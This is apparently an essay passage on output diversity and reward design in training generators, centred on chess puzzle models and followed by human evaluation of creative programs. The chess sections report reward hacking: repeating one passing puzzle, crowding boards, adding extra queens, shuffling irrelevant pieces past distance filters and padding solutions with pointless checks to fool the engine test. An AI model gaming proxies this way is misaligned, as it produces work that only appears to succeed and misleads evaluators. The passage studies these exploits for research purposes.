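On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the underlying method succeeded 91.6% of the time. With a reward for varied locations, the success rate was 90.5% and the diversity of locations rose by about half. A reward for varied actions lowered success to 86.8% when diversity was measured as distance, but left it at 91.6% when diversity was measured as volume. Fu and colleagues measured diversity only over successful attempts, so unusual failures can't have inflated the diversity gains.

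On the task of putting a spray bottle in a cabinet, the ordinary agent took the same route in seven of eight attempts. TJPO's agent took three different routes across its eight attempts, all of which succeeded.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether the extra routes were useful. They picked tasks with known alternative solutions, then either told the agent to avoid certain locations or made locations unavailable. With λ at 0.5, TJPO's agent obeyed the restriction and finished the task 85.4% of the time, against 77.1% for the ordinary agent. When locations became unavailable, it succeeded 85.4% of the time, against 77.9%. On the unaltered tasks it did slightly worse, at 97.5% against 99.2%. The same simulator supplied the training reward and measured success, so the evaluation was not independent. This matters less here because the task is to put an object in the right place, which the simulator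 can check directly. The advantage would presumably be smaller on tasks with only one solution.

### Where training loses variety

All these methods act late in training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety was left in a model's outputs by then. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models with published versions from every training stage, and sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks.

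The base model goes through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it imitates example responses, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The Think version imitated step-by-step reasoning from two teacher models. The Instruct version started from Think's fine-tuned model and imitated responses from a wider range of sources. The table shows the change in diversity of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

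| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

If DPO had lost no variety and the other stages had had the same effects, Instruct would have ended with about 57% of the base model's diversity, but Think with only about 42%. Better selection of training pairs can therefore prevent a sizeable loss in Instruct but very little in Think. To recover the variety that fine-tuning removed, a designer has to bring in responses that the model no longer writes, as ReDiPO does. Instruct's fine-tuning also supports this, since its broader examples restored a median of 40% of the variety that Think's fine-tuning had removed. However, Karouzos and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of the data from that of the different starting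 points.

They also made Think answer without writing out its reasoning, in case the format was limiting it. Accuracy fell by 18 to 32 percentage points on mathematics and by 20 to 32 on writing code, while variety in the final answers hardly changed. They conclude that no change made when the model is used can restore the lost variety on its own, but this one test isn't enough to establish that.

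Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers and not worth keeping. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of variety among all responses with the loss among correct ones. In one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained when they counted only correct programs, so training had mostly removed variety among incorrect programs. The figure was 38% in a second programming set, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 83% for instructions with exact format rules. A gate removes variety among wrong answers by design, so only the narrowing among correct answers calls for a reward for diversity.

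Creative writing has no such test. The effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both Think and Instruct. Vocabulary measures did not detect this loss, and Think's score on one of them rose from 0.23 to 0.80 as its stories became more alike. GPT-4.1-mini preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. This judge was not fully independent of Instruct, whose training examples included responses from GPT-4.1, but Think did equally well with training examples from other models. The versions trained only by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of the base model's variety and won about half of their comparisons with it, so their stories were no better. Measuring how much worthwhile variety was lost would require first deciding which of the base model's stories were worth reading.

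## How chess puzzle generators exploited pass/fail rewards

Chess puzzles fall between mathematics problems and stories. A chess engine, a program that searches ahead for the best move, can check whether a position has only one winning move, but not whether people would enjoy finding it. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) trained a puzzle generator with a pass/fail reward made up of two tests. The generator still exploited the reward, and the researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, recorded the exploits and the rules they added in response.

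### Two tests and three rewards

The generator is a small language model with 200 million parameters. It writes a position as a string of 77 tokens, which give the contents of each square, whose turn it is and a few other details. It first learned to imitate 4.4 million puzzles from Lichess, a chess website that takes its puzzles from games played there.

The first test is for a unique solution. The engine Stockfish estimates the player's winning chances after each move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A position passes if the best move is at least 0.5 ahead of the second best. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, use the same test and give the formula

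winning chances = 2/(1 + e^(−0.00368*c*)) − 1,

where *c* is Stockfish's evaluation in hundredths of a pawn. A move that leaves the player the equivalent of three pawns ahead has winning chances of 0.50, so the position passes if every other move leaves the game level or worse. Lichess itself requires a gap of 0.7, which in the same situation takes a lead of about 4.7 pawns. If the solution forces checkmate within 15 moves, a second way to force mate disqualifies the position.

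The second test is for a counter-intuitive solution, a move that looks bad or doesn't come to mind at first. Feng and colleagues treated a shallow search as a stand-in for a player's intuition and a deep search as a stand-in for the truth. Their score depends mainly on the *critical depth*, the depth at which Stockfish first finds the move that it still prefers after its longest search. Depth is roughly the number of moves the engine looks ahead, counting both sides. In Selkee and colleagues' version,

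score = 0.8 × (critical depth/50) − 0.1 × (value of the captured piece/9),

and a position passes at 0.1. A solution that captures nothing therefore passes at a depth of 7, while one that starts by capturing a queen, worth 9, passes only at 13.

Feng and colleagues chose the weights using 84 positions they had labelled counter-intuitive or ordinary, then tested them on 41 more. They used average precision, which is 1 if every counter-intuitive position ranks above every ordinary one, and a little over 0.5 for a random order of the 41. The chosen score reached 0.74, as did critical depth alone. On about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, the score correlated moderately with the puzzle's difficulty rating (0.34) and hardly at all with its popularity among players (0.02).

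A position earned a reward of 1 if it passed both tests, 0 if it was legal but failed either test, and −2 if it was illegal. Before reinforcement learning, 99% of the generator's positions were legal, 23% had a unique solution and 0.93% were counter-intuitive. Only 0.22% passed both tests, compared with 2.1% of Lichess puzzles. Filtering would therefore have needed about 450 positions for each puzzle, and reinforcement learning was meant to raise the pass rate. The imitation stage was essential because a network that started from random weights never produced a valid position.

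### The same puzzle again and again

The first version of the training added an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for unpredictable output that is commonly used to prevent collapse. With the bonus weighted at 0.01 or 0.02, the average reward climbed towards 1 after several hundred steps. Nearly every position passed both tests, but the model had found one puzzle that passed and kept producing it.

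Every copy of that puzzle legitimately passed both tests, because it was a legal position with one solution that the engine had to search to some depth to find. The tests applied to one position at a time, so they couldn't detect repetition. But later in training the model produced mostly illegal positions, which earned a reward of −2.

Raising the weight on the bonus to 0.04 prevented the collapse, but the average reward never rose above 0. The model filled the board with pieces, often in dense clusters. Filling the board is an easy way to raise entropy, because an occupied square can hold any of six kinds of piece in either colour, while a square that is always empty adds no entropy. The bonus had no upper limit, so the model kept gaining from added entropy even after the positions had stopped looking like chess.

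### Pass marks for variety

Feng and colleagues next made variety a requirement. Their *entropy filter* rewarded a passing puzzle only if the model's average entropy while writing it reached a fixed mark, which was 0.6 in the best set-up. The filter gave no extra reward for entropy above that mark. On its own, the filter slowed the collapse but did not make training stable.

The researchers then compared each passing puzzle with an archive of earlier ones. They measured *board distance* as the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one position's string into the other's, which is roughly the number of pieces that have to change. In the final set-up, a puzzle had to be at least 6 edits away from the other passing puzzles in its batch and from a sample of 2,000 in the archive. Together, the entropy filter and the archive comparison gave the first stable run.

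But when the researchers looked at the puzzles from this run, many had the same tactic and the same solution. The model had kept the few pieces that made the solution work and rearranged the others. This was enough to pass the filter, which required only a minimum distance. The result illustrates the displacement argument and closely resembles the earlier invented example of a worthless puzzle with a decorative corner.

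The next filter compared solutions. When Feng and colleagues evaluated finished models, they compared the first six moves of each solution, but this proved too strict for training, so they compared only the first move. Together, the three filters kept training stable for 5,000 steps, with a high share of positions that both passed the tests and counted as new. Repeats earned 0. (The formula printed in the paper would still give them 1, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

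A mirror image of an old puzzle can easily pass comparisons of both boards and first moves. Apart from castling, chess works the same when the board is flipped from left to right, but flipping moves every piece to another square and turns a rook move to g6 into a rook move to b6. Feng and colleagues don't report this trick, but Selkee and colleagues, who used similar filters, report that their generator's puzzles on similar themes still tended to use similar ideas even when the main moves differed.

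Each puzzle added to the archive made similar puzzles less likely to earn a reward, so the model had to keep moving to new kinds of position, much as in novelty search. When the researchers kept the filters but stopped updating the model, the rate at which it found new puzzles fell towards zero. They therefore describe the training as a continuing search, with no single best model at the end.

### Too many queens

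Another exploit was to add extra pieces that are rare in real games, such as a second white queen or a third black knight. The resulting positions are often legal, because a pawn that reaches the far side of the board can become another piece. Without a rule against such positions, their share of the output rose above 30%.

The extra pieces increased both the entropy and the reward. They may have raised the reward by giving the engine more to search. Feng and colleagues suggest that Stockfish was slow on a group of their generated puzzles probably because the many pieces created too many lines to examine. If the extra pieces raised the reward this way, the model was exploiting the quality test as well as the entropy bonus.

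The researchers set the reward to 0 for any position in which a side had more pieces of some kind than it starts the game with. The share of such positions fell to about 5%. The rule is crude because it also rejects good puzzles in which a player has already promoted a pawn to a second queen, but a program can check it exactly.

Two other measures kept the positions closer to real games. The first was a KL penalty for moving away from the model trained on Lichess data. With an entropy bonus of 0.03, a KL weight of 0.01 let entropy rise to the levels at which the crowded boards had appeared, but a weight of 0.03 prevented this. The second was to start the archive with about 100,000 Lichess puzzles that passed both tests. Each training step drew 16 puzzles from the archive, so the model kept seeing examples from real games.

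### Puzzles that are hard only for engines

None of these rules fixed the weakness in the counter-intuitiveness test, which measures how hard a solution is for Stockfish. The generator learned to make positions artificially complicated for engines, for example by letting the losing side give a series of pointless checks. Each check and its reply push the win back two moves. A solution that the engine would otherwise find at depth 3 might need depth 7, which is enough to pass, although a person would see that the checks only delay the end.

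The strong chess players who reviewed high-scoring positions found other faults of this kind, including long exchanges of pieces, very long checkmates and solutions that required only brute calculation. Feng and colleagues put some of the positions hardest for Stockfish in a separate section of their published booklet, as puzzles adversarial to chess engines.

The pass/fail gate did not reward the model for adding more checks once a position passed. But a position that reaches a depth of 7 through pointless checks earns the same reward as one that reaches it through a fine sacrifice, so training favours whichever is easier to produce.

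### From 0.22% to 2.5%

By the end of reinforcement learning, 2.5% of the generator's positions passed both tests, more than ten times the rate beforehand and slightly above the rate among Lichess puzzles. The best generator trained only to imitate Lichess puzzles reached 0.4%, though it used a different architecture.

Nearly all of the gain came from the second test. The share of positions with a unique solution stayed at about 20%, so about one in eight of these must have been counter-intuitive by the end, compared with about one in 107 before. The joint reward helps to explain this, because at the start, making another 1% of the positions with a unique solution counter-intuitive would have raised the pass rate by 0.23 percentage points, while giving another 1% of all positions a unique solution would have raised it by only 0.01. As with the all-or-nothing medical checklists, improvement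 was rewarded most on the test that the model failed most often, which here was also the test with the known weakness.

The pass rate can't show how many passing puzzles were good, because a puzzle that passed because of pointless checks still counts as a success. Board distance, solution distance and entropy also rose during training, but the filters used these same measures. The ratings chess experts gave to selected puzzles are better evidence of quality.

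### Lost checkmates and late swings

The tests also stopped the generator from producing some good puzzles. Feng and colleagues wrote programs that detect themes such as sacrifices and named checkmate patterns, and ran them only after training. Most themes remained about as common as before, but three patterns, Anastasia's mate, the hook mate and the double bishop mate, had disappeared.

No training example of these three patterns had reached the counter-intuitiveness mark of 0.1, so the model never saw one among the selected Lichess puzzles in the archive. Its own attempts at them presumably earned 0, while other kinds of puzzle sometimes earned 1. The KL penalty did little to stop the model from dropping these patterns, because dropping a pattern that makes up 1% of the original output adds only about 0.01 nats to the KL divergence.

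The pass mark itself excluded a whole kind of puzzle, so the model was not exploiting a loophole. A filter with the same mark would also have excluded these puzzles, but it would have left the generator able to produce them if the designer later lowered the mark. Training changes the generator, so lowering the mark afterwards might not bring them back. The diversity filters didn't help because they applied only to puzzles that had already passed.

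The other side effect appeared after more than 5,000 training steps, when reward and entropy began to move in opposite directions. Feng and colleagues think the model had reached the limit of what the reward and the filters allowed together, so a few small updates could shift it from one aim to the other. A strict filter may make this worse, because a puzzle just below the entropy mark gets no reward while one just above it gets the full reward. The researchers suggest two remedies, neither of which they had tested: replacing the strict mark with a Lagrange multiplier that adjusts during training, or using an algorithm designed to settle on a final model.

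### Extra reward above the mark

Selkee and colleagues, including two members of the earlier team, wanted players to be able to choose what to practise. Their generator is a *masked diffusion model*. It starts with the whole position hidden and reveals the parts in any order, so a user can request particular themes or fix some of the pieces in advance. They tried two sets of rewards, called v1 and v2.

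In both runs, an illegal position earned −2. A legal position earned 0 unless it had a unique solution, matched the requested themes, had no surplus pieces and differed enough from other puzzles. Counter-intuitiveness was no longer one of the gates. Instead, a position that passed all of them earned more the higher its counter-intuitiveness score *r*:

v1: reward = 10*r*, or 0 if *r* is negative

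v2: reward = 1 + 20*r*

The table shows the three rewards for puzzles that pass every other test. The second row uses a score close to the average for unique, on-theme puzzles late in the v2 run.

| Puzzle | *r* | Feng and colleagues | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captures a queen, found at depth 1 | −0.084 | 0 | 0 | −0.68 |
| Average puzzle | 0.0085 | 0 | 0.085 | 1.17 |
| Exactly at the old mark | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
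| Captures nothing, found at depth 25 | 0.4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Under v1, a puzzle at the old mark received about 12 times the reward of an average one. Under v2 the ratio was only 2.6, because every ordinary puzzle also received a reward of 1. Oddly, v2 gives a smaller reward to a puzzle that starts with an obvious queen capture than to a legal position that fails the gates.

Both runs started from the same model, and their results differed as expected from these numbers. The last two rows give the average distance between each puzzle with a unique solution and the most similar other such puzzle.

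| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique solution | 43.7% | 38.0% | 66.2% |
| Counter-intuitive, among those with a unique solution | 0.93% | 2.23% | 0.36% |
| Passed both tests | 0.41% | 0.85% | 0.23% |
| Unique solution and requested themes | 22.4% | 16.4% | 42.3% |
| Board distance | 11.70 | 15.15 | 12.12 |
| Solution distance | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

The v1 run doubled the share of positions that passed both tests, but its boards became more different from one another while its solutions became more alike. Feng and colleagues had found the same combination when their model rearranged irrelevant pieces. Selkee and colleagues attribute the larger board distances to a strong entropy bonus. These distances began to fall rapidly after 3,000 steps, and the run later collapsed. The figures in the table come from step 3,500, which the researchers chose because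 variety had not yet fallen far.

The v2 run showed no real sign of collapse in 25,000 steps. Selkee and colleagues credit this mainly to a change outside the reward. In v1 the model chose its own solutions, but in v2 the program chose parts of the best move at random and the model had to build a position around them, so it could not rely on a single solution. Another new filter required the opponent's replies to differ.

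During the v2 run, the average counter-intuitiveness score of unique, on-theme puzzles rose slightly, from below 0.0075 to above 0.0085, even though the number of puzzles reaching 0.1 fell by almost half. A reward that rises steadily with the score can produce this pattern, because many small improvements add as much to the average as a few large ones. A designer who needs puzzles above a particular mark could therefore see the average reward improve while getting fewer usable puzzles.

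The v1 model kept the full range of themes, including mates in one move, which almost never count as counter-intuitive. The program requested a theme and compared the resulting puzzles only with others from the same request, so simple themes did not compete with difficult ones. Feng and colleagues did not request themes. This suggests that setting expectations separately for each kind of puzzle, much as MAP-Elites compares designs only within a cell, could remedy their loss of checkmates. This has a drawback, since the share of unique puzzles that matched their requested themes fell from 84% to 74% in v1.

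### Why the two papers are no clean test

With a pass/fail reward, Feng and colleagues raised the pass rate more than tenfold, while a reward that rose with the score only doubled it in v1 and lowered it in v2. This doesn't by itself show that the pass/fail reward works better, because the pass rate was exactly what Feng and colleagues' reward measured. Selkee and colleagues also rewarded requested themes and higher scores, and say that they were not trying to beat the earlier puzzle rates.

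The experiments also used different kinds of generator, training algorithms and diversity filters, and they started from different pass rates (0.22% and 0.41%). Even comparing v1 with v2 doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because they used different entropy bonuses and KL penalties, and only v2 fixed parts of the best move.

Feng and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search that came closer to maximising the same measures. It started from positions in existing data, added and removed pieces or played random moves, and kept the positions with the best combined scores for uniqueness, counter-intuitiveness and any further constraints. Long runs with many changes produced positions far from normal chess, and one published example has two white queens. But the search had no rule for realism and no KL penalty. The pass/fail generator had also filled its boards with pieces before the researchers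 added such rules, so maximisation alone doesn't explain the crowding.

A fair test would start two runs from the same model, with the same filters, penalties and number of steps. One run would give every passing puzzle a reward of 1, and the other would give higher-scoring puzzles a larger reward. Chess players would judge random samples of the passing puzzles from both runs, without knowing which run produced them, and count those that relied on tricks such as pointless checks. Neither paper includes this comparison.

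## Human judgement of work that passes the tests

When people judge a program's output, someone has to decide what to ask them and which ratings count as success. Ritchie (2007) offers 18 formulas for this in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, and most of them apply thresholds to people's ratings.

### Ritchie's criteria

Ritchie starts from two ratings between 0 and 1. *Typicality* measures how clearly an item belongs to its intended kind, and *value* measures how good it is. For example, people judging the output of the joke generator JAPE said whether each item was a joke and how funny it was. Ritchie includes typicality because the poetry and joke generators of the time often produced things that people would not recognise as poems or jokes.

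One criterion looks at the typical items and asks how many of them are good:

(items with typicality ≥ α and value ≥ γ) / (items with typicality ≥ α) > θ.

Another looks for good items that depart from the norm, as a share of everything the program produced:

(items with typicality ≤ β and value ≥ γ) / (all items) > θ.

The thresholds α, β and γ sort single items, while θ applies to the output as a whole. Some of the other criteria compare θ with average typicality or average value, so a few excellent poems can make up for many bad ones.

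Ritchie doesn't fix the thresholds, and the results depend heavily on them. In 2002 Gervás applied the criteria to 168 short stanzas by WASP, a program that writes Spanish verse modelled on a sixteenth-century sonnet. Volunteers rated the grammar and beauty of each stanza. The table, from Ritchie's review of the study, shows how the results change when different thresholds are applied to the same ratings. Gervás used one typicality threshold for both α and β.

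| Typicality mark | Value mark | Good stanzas | Good, among typical stanzas | Good and untypical, among all stanzas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 24% | 36% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 57% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 68% | 77% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 68% | 89% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 24% | 28% | 0% |

WASP's share of good and untypical stanzas is 0%, 5% or 21%, depending on the pass marks used. Anyone who chose the marks after seeing the ratings could make the program look conventional or adventurous.

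Ritchie suggests taking the marks from ratings of human work. Haenen and Rauchas had done this in 2006 with 21 computer-generated melodies. Sixteen passed a mark near the middle of the quality scale, but only eight passed a mark of 3.87 out of 5, the average rating of melodies by human composers. The second mark has a clear meaning but is demanding, because about half of the human melodies would fail it too if their ratings were spread evenly around the average.

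The question that judges answer matters as much as the pass mark. For one version of Dupond, a program that rewords sentences, half of its sentences counted as good when value meant keeping the original meaning, but only 5% did when value meant being easier to understand. A study of Divago, a program that invents concepts by blending existing ones, used no human ratings. It measured value by how well each concept fitted a goal, the same measure that guided Divago's search. In one of three tests, Divago's invented creatures got an average value of 1.0, the maximum. Ritchie objects that such changes to how value is measured keep the formulas but alter their meaning. The Divago result has the same weakness as grading a language model with the reward model used to train it.

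### Judging only the product

Jordanous (2022), in *Should we pursue SOTA in Computational Creativity?*, says that researchers now seldom use Ritchie's criteria. She mentions two difficulties. Users have to agree on suitable thresholds for each field, and the criteria judge only what a program produces, not how it works. Lamb and colleagues (2018), in a survey of ways to evaluate creative programs, also question the reliability and validity of many of the methods.

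Ritchie ignored the process on purpose, because people usually judge a painter or a poet without knowing what went on in the artist's mind. He also wanted to find out which computing methods lead to creative results, and a definition of creativity that already favoured certain methods would make that question circular. Margaret Boden, whose work on creativity Ritchie draws on, argues instead that the process matters for both people and computers.

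Only the finished puzzle matters to someone solving it, but how the puzzles were selected affects any judgement of the generator. A program that makes ten good puzzles in ten attempts and a person who picks ten good puzzles out of a million can produce equally good booklets. Ritchie's formulas give different results for the two only if the judges also rate the rejected puzzles, or at least a random sample of them.

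People may also find it hard to say whether something is creative. In case studies that Jordanous describes in *Creativity vs quality* (2018), one participant struggled to distinguish "like" or "approve" from "think it's creative". Researchers also mix up these two questions. Her 2011 survey covered 75 programs, all presented as creative. Researchers had assessed 26 of them for creativity and 32 for quality or accuracy. She argues that quality is part of creativity but not a substitute for it.

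### Forty chess puzzles

Feng and colleagues asked eight chess experts, with Lichess ratings between 2000 and 2400, to judge 40 puzzles. Ten came from each of four sources:

- puzzles that Lichess had taken from real games;
- puzzles from the generator trained with pass/fail rewards, which a program selected;
- puzzles from three chess books;
- computer-generated puzzles from the researchers' booklet, which people had helped to choose.

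Every puzzle, including those from the books, had passed the tests for a unique, counter-intuitive solution. The researchers also made sure each source had the same mix of seven themes, such as sacrifices and underpromotion (turning a pawn into a piece weaker than a queen). The experts saw the puzzles in random order and rated each from 0 (poor) to 3 (perfect) on five qualities. The table gives the averages and standard deviations.

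| Source | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness | Difficulty | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess | 1.70 ± 0.20 | 1.49 ± 0.17 | 1.70 ± 0.18 | 2.41 ± 0.34 | 2.53 ± 0.41 |
| Generator, automatic selection | 2.10 ± 0.37 | 1.96 ± 0.19 | 1.98 ± 0.19 | 2.59 ± 0.24 | 2.28 ± 0.38 |
| Books | 2.39 ± 0.39 | 2.22 ± 0.30 | 2.05 ± 0.20 | 2.60 ± 0.33 | 2.74 ± 0.45 |
| Booklet | 2.48 ± 0.25 | 2.56 ± 0.24 | 2.12 ± 0.20 | 2.39 ± 0.15 | 2.59 ± 0.33 |

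All 40 puzzles passed both tests, but average creativity differs by 0.78 points between the lowest and highest source, about a quarter of the scale. The tests set a minimum, and quality still varies widely above it.

The study can't show how useful that minimum is, because the experts saw no puzzles that had failed. Those puzzles might have scored far lower or about the same. The checks also excluded some book puzzles that people had admired enough to print, because the researchers' analysis with Stockfish showed that they had more than one solution or lacked the expected theme.

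Feng and colleagues report that experts found the booklet puzzles more creative than the book puzzles, but the difference is only 0.09. If the standard deviations describe variation among the eight experts, that is about half a standard error, so the two are better treated as tied. The booklet's lead over the books for fun is 0.34, or about 2.5 standard errors. Its lead over the automatic selection for creativity is also about 2.5 standard errors, and the automatic selection's lead over Lichess is slightly larger. These rough calculations treat the ratings for different sources as independent. Another ten puzzles from the same source could also easily have a different average.

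The four sources rank in the same order for creativity, fun and counter-intuitiveness. The experts may have had the same trouble as Jordanous's participant, or good puzzles may have all three qualities. The experts did judge difficulty separately, as the booklet puzzles were the most fun and, by a small margin, the easiest.

### Who chose the puzzles

To select puzzles automatically, the researchers took a million from the generator and a million from Lichess, ranked them by the counter-intuitiveness score and used the top ones for each theme rather than a random sample of those that passed. At the pass rates reported elsewhere in the paper, more than 20,000 from each source would have passed. The researchers used ten, so the proxy served first as a pass mark and then as a quantity to maximise.

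This makes the ratings hard to interpret as evidence about gates. The highest-scoring puzzles are the most likely to contain tricks such as pointless checks, so an ordinary passing puzzle might be better than these ten, or worse if the score still tracks quality above the pass mark. Rating ten passing puzzles drawn at random from the same generator would have helped to settle this.

Work on the booklet began with a similar ranking. The researchers generated about 4 million positions by several methods, sorted them by reward and showed the best to chess players at Google. The players enjoyed them but did not think they reached the level of published compositions. The researchers then wrote programs to detect themes from the chess literature. For each theme, players with international ratings of 2200 to 2300 reviewed the 50 highest-scoring puzzles and picked a few.

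People were still needed because the theme detectors accepted poor examples of a theme. An *attacking withdrawal*, for instance, is a retreat that helps an attack. An early detector accepted a rook move that only prevented checkmate, and a corrected version accepted a bishop retreat that only avoided capture. The final version still accepted a knight retreat that fitted the definition but had little to do with what made the position interesting. Feng and colleagues found no way to measure how central a theme is to a puzzle, though a strong player can judge this from the solution.

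The booklet puzzles scored 0.38 higher for creativity and 0.60 higher for fun than the automatically selected ones. Human choice is the most likely reason, but the booklet also drew on more positions and more kinds of generator. The paper's acknowledgements list one group of people for both this study and other rating tasks that guided the research, so some of the experts may have influenced the selection they later judged. Even if they did not, strong players both chose and rated the puzzles, and beginners might have preferred different ones.

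People therefore made the final selection for the most successful machine-generated sets. This is practical for a booklet, since reviewing 50 puzzles for each of a dozen themes means about 600 in total. But people can't review the millions of positions generated in a training run, so the tests there have to work without them.

### Difficult puzzles and popular ones

The automatic selection was as difficult as the book puzzles but less fun. A similar gap appears in data from ordinary players. Lichess rates a puzzle's difficulty by treating each attempt as a game between the solver and the puzzle. Solvers can also vote for or against the puzzle, and the weighted votes give it a popularity score from −100 to 100.

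Counter-intuitiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in difficulty (a correlation of 0.34) and less than 0.1% of the variation in popularity (a correlation of 0.02). Feng and colleagues tried two other versions of the score and got nearly the same result with both, so weighting the engine's statistics differently would probably not have helped.

These figures don't prove that players are indifferent to counter-intuitive puzzles. Only about 2% of Lichess puzzles reach the pass mark of 0.1, so the correlation mostly reflects differences among puzzles that fail, and those that pass could be very popular without changing it much. Comparing the average popularity of puzzles just above and just below the mark would test this, and would also test whether the mark is in a sensible place.

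Iqbal developed a score for the beauty of chess problems and checked it against expert judgements. According to Feng and colleagues, he found that problems that took an engine longer to solve did not score higher.

### Differences in taste

A popularity score can also be near zero because people disagree. If half the solvers love a puzzle and the other half dislike it, their votes cancel out.

Chess experts disagree in this way about the *king on tour*, in which a player marches the king across the board instead of keeping it safe. Some consider this creative because it breaks a habit most players follow without thinking. Others find it dull because it takes so much calculation. Feng and colleagues say such differences are common across themes.

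Three well-known experts, Amatzia Avni, Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler, reviewed the booklet and praised its creativity and beauty. Their opinion carries weight, but the researchers took their themes from books that included one by Avni and another co-written by Levitt. The selection was therefore designed to find the kind of puzzle that two of the three reviewers had already recommended.

Averages hide such differences. Suppose half the solvers give puzzle A a perfect 3 and the other half give it a 0, while everyone gives puzzle B a 1.6. A pass mark of 1.55 would reject A, which averages 1.5, and accept B. A booklet of ten puzzles like A, five for each half of the solvers, would also average 1.5, and a booklet of ten puzzles like B would average 1.6. But every solver would find five perfect puzzles in the first booklet and none in the second.

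The essay *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* makes this argument about the language models of 2024. It says that research on "preference learning" rarely models any individual's preferences, because the datasets pool many people's choices and the models learn only what is popular overall. It cites the developers of DPO, who found that people disagreed up to 35% of the time about simple summaries and took this as a reason to accept language models as judges. The essay instead sees the disagreement as a reason to doubt that there is a single human preference to learn.

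The harm from pooling votes depends on the kind of disagreement. If people choose inconsistently between two summaries they like about equally, averaging removes the noise. But if a third of readers consistently prefer a different style, a model trained on everyone's votes learns to give those readers the version they like less. Telling these cases apart requires several votes from each person and a record of who cast each vote.

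As puzzle A shows, setting a pass mark for the average rating rather than maximising it doesn't solve this problem. A designer could instead accept anything that reaches the mark with at least one sizeable group of readers. The usual advice for evaluator ensembles is to require every evaluator to agree, which makes exploits harder. Unanimity suits questions with a right answer, such as whether a puzzle has one solution, but on questions of taste it removes everything that some people love and others dislike. The more lenient rule is easier to exploit, because a trick has to fool only one group.

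Another option is to let each user steer the final choice. The essay's example is Midjourney, an image generator whose pictures had a recognisable house style. Its developers added controls for reducing that style, and also a form of personalisation, which the essay calls still weak but an improvement.

The essay argues against using human raters for the measuring, however. It says that they are slow and expensive, and that some now secretly use AI to produce their ratings. It also claims that ordinary people rating poems prefer the repetitive style of heavily trained models, so asking more people would not necessarily reward variety. It proposes a set of automatic tests instead. In one, a language model answers rough estimation questions, such as how many piano tuners work in Chicago. The test uses accuracy as a gate, discarding answers that are wrong by a factor of more than 100, and then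 measures how varied the rest are. This works because the questions have known answers. Many of the proposed tests for stories rely on language-model judges or numerical similarity measures, so they would need checking against readers' opinions before anyone used them as targets.
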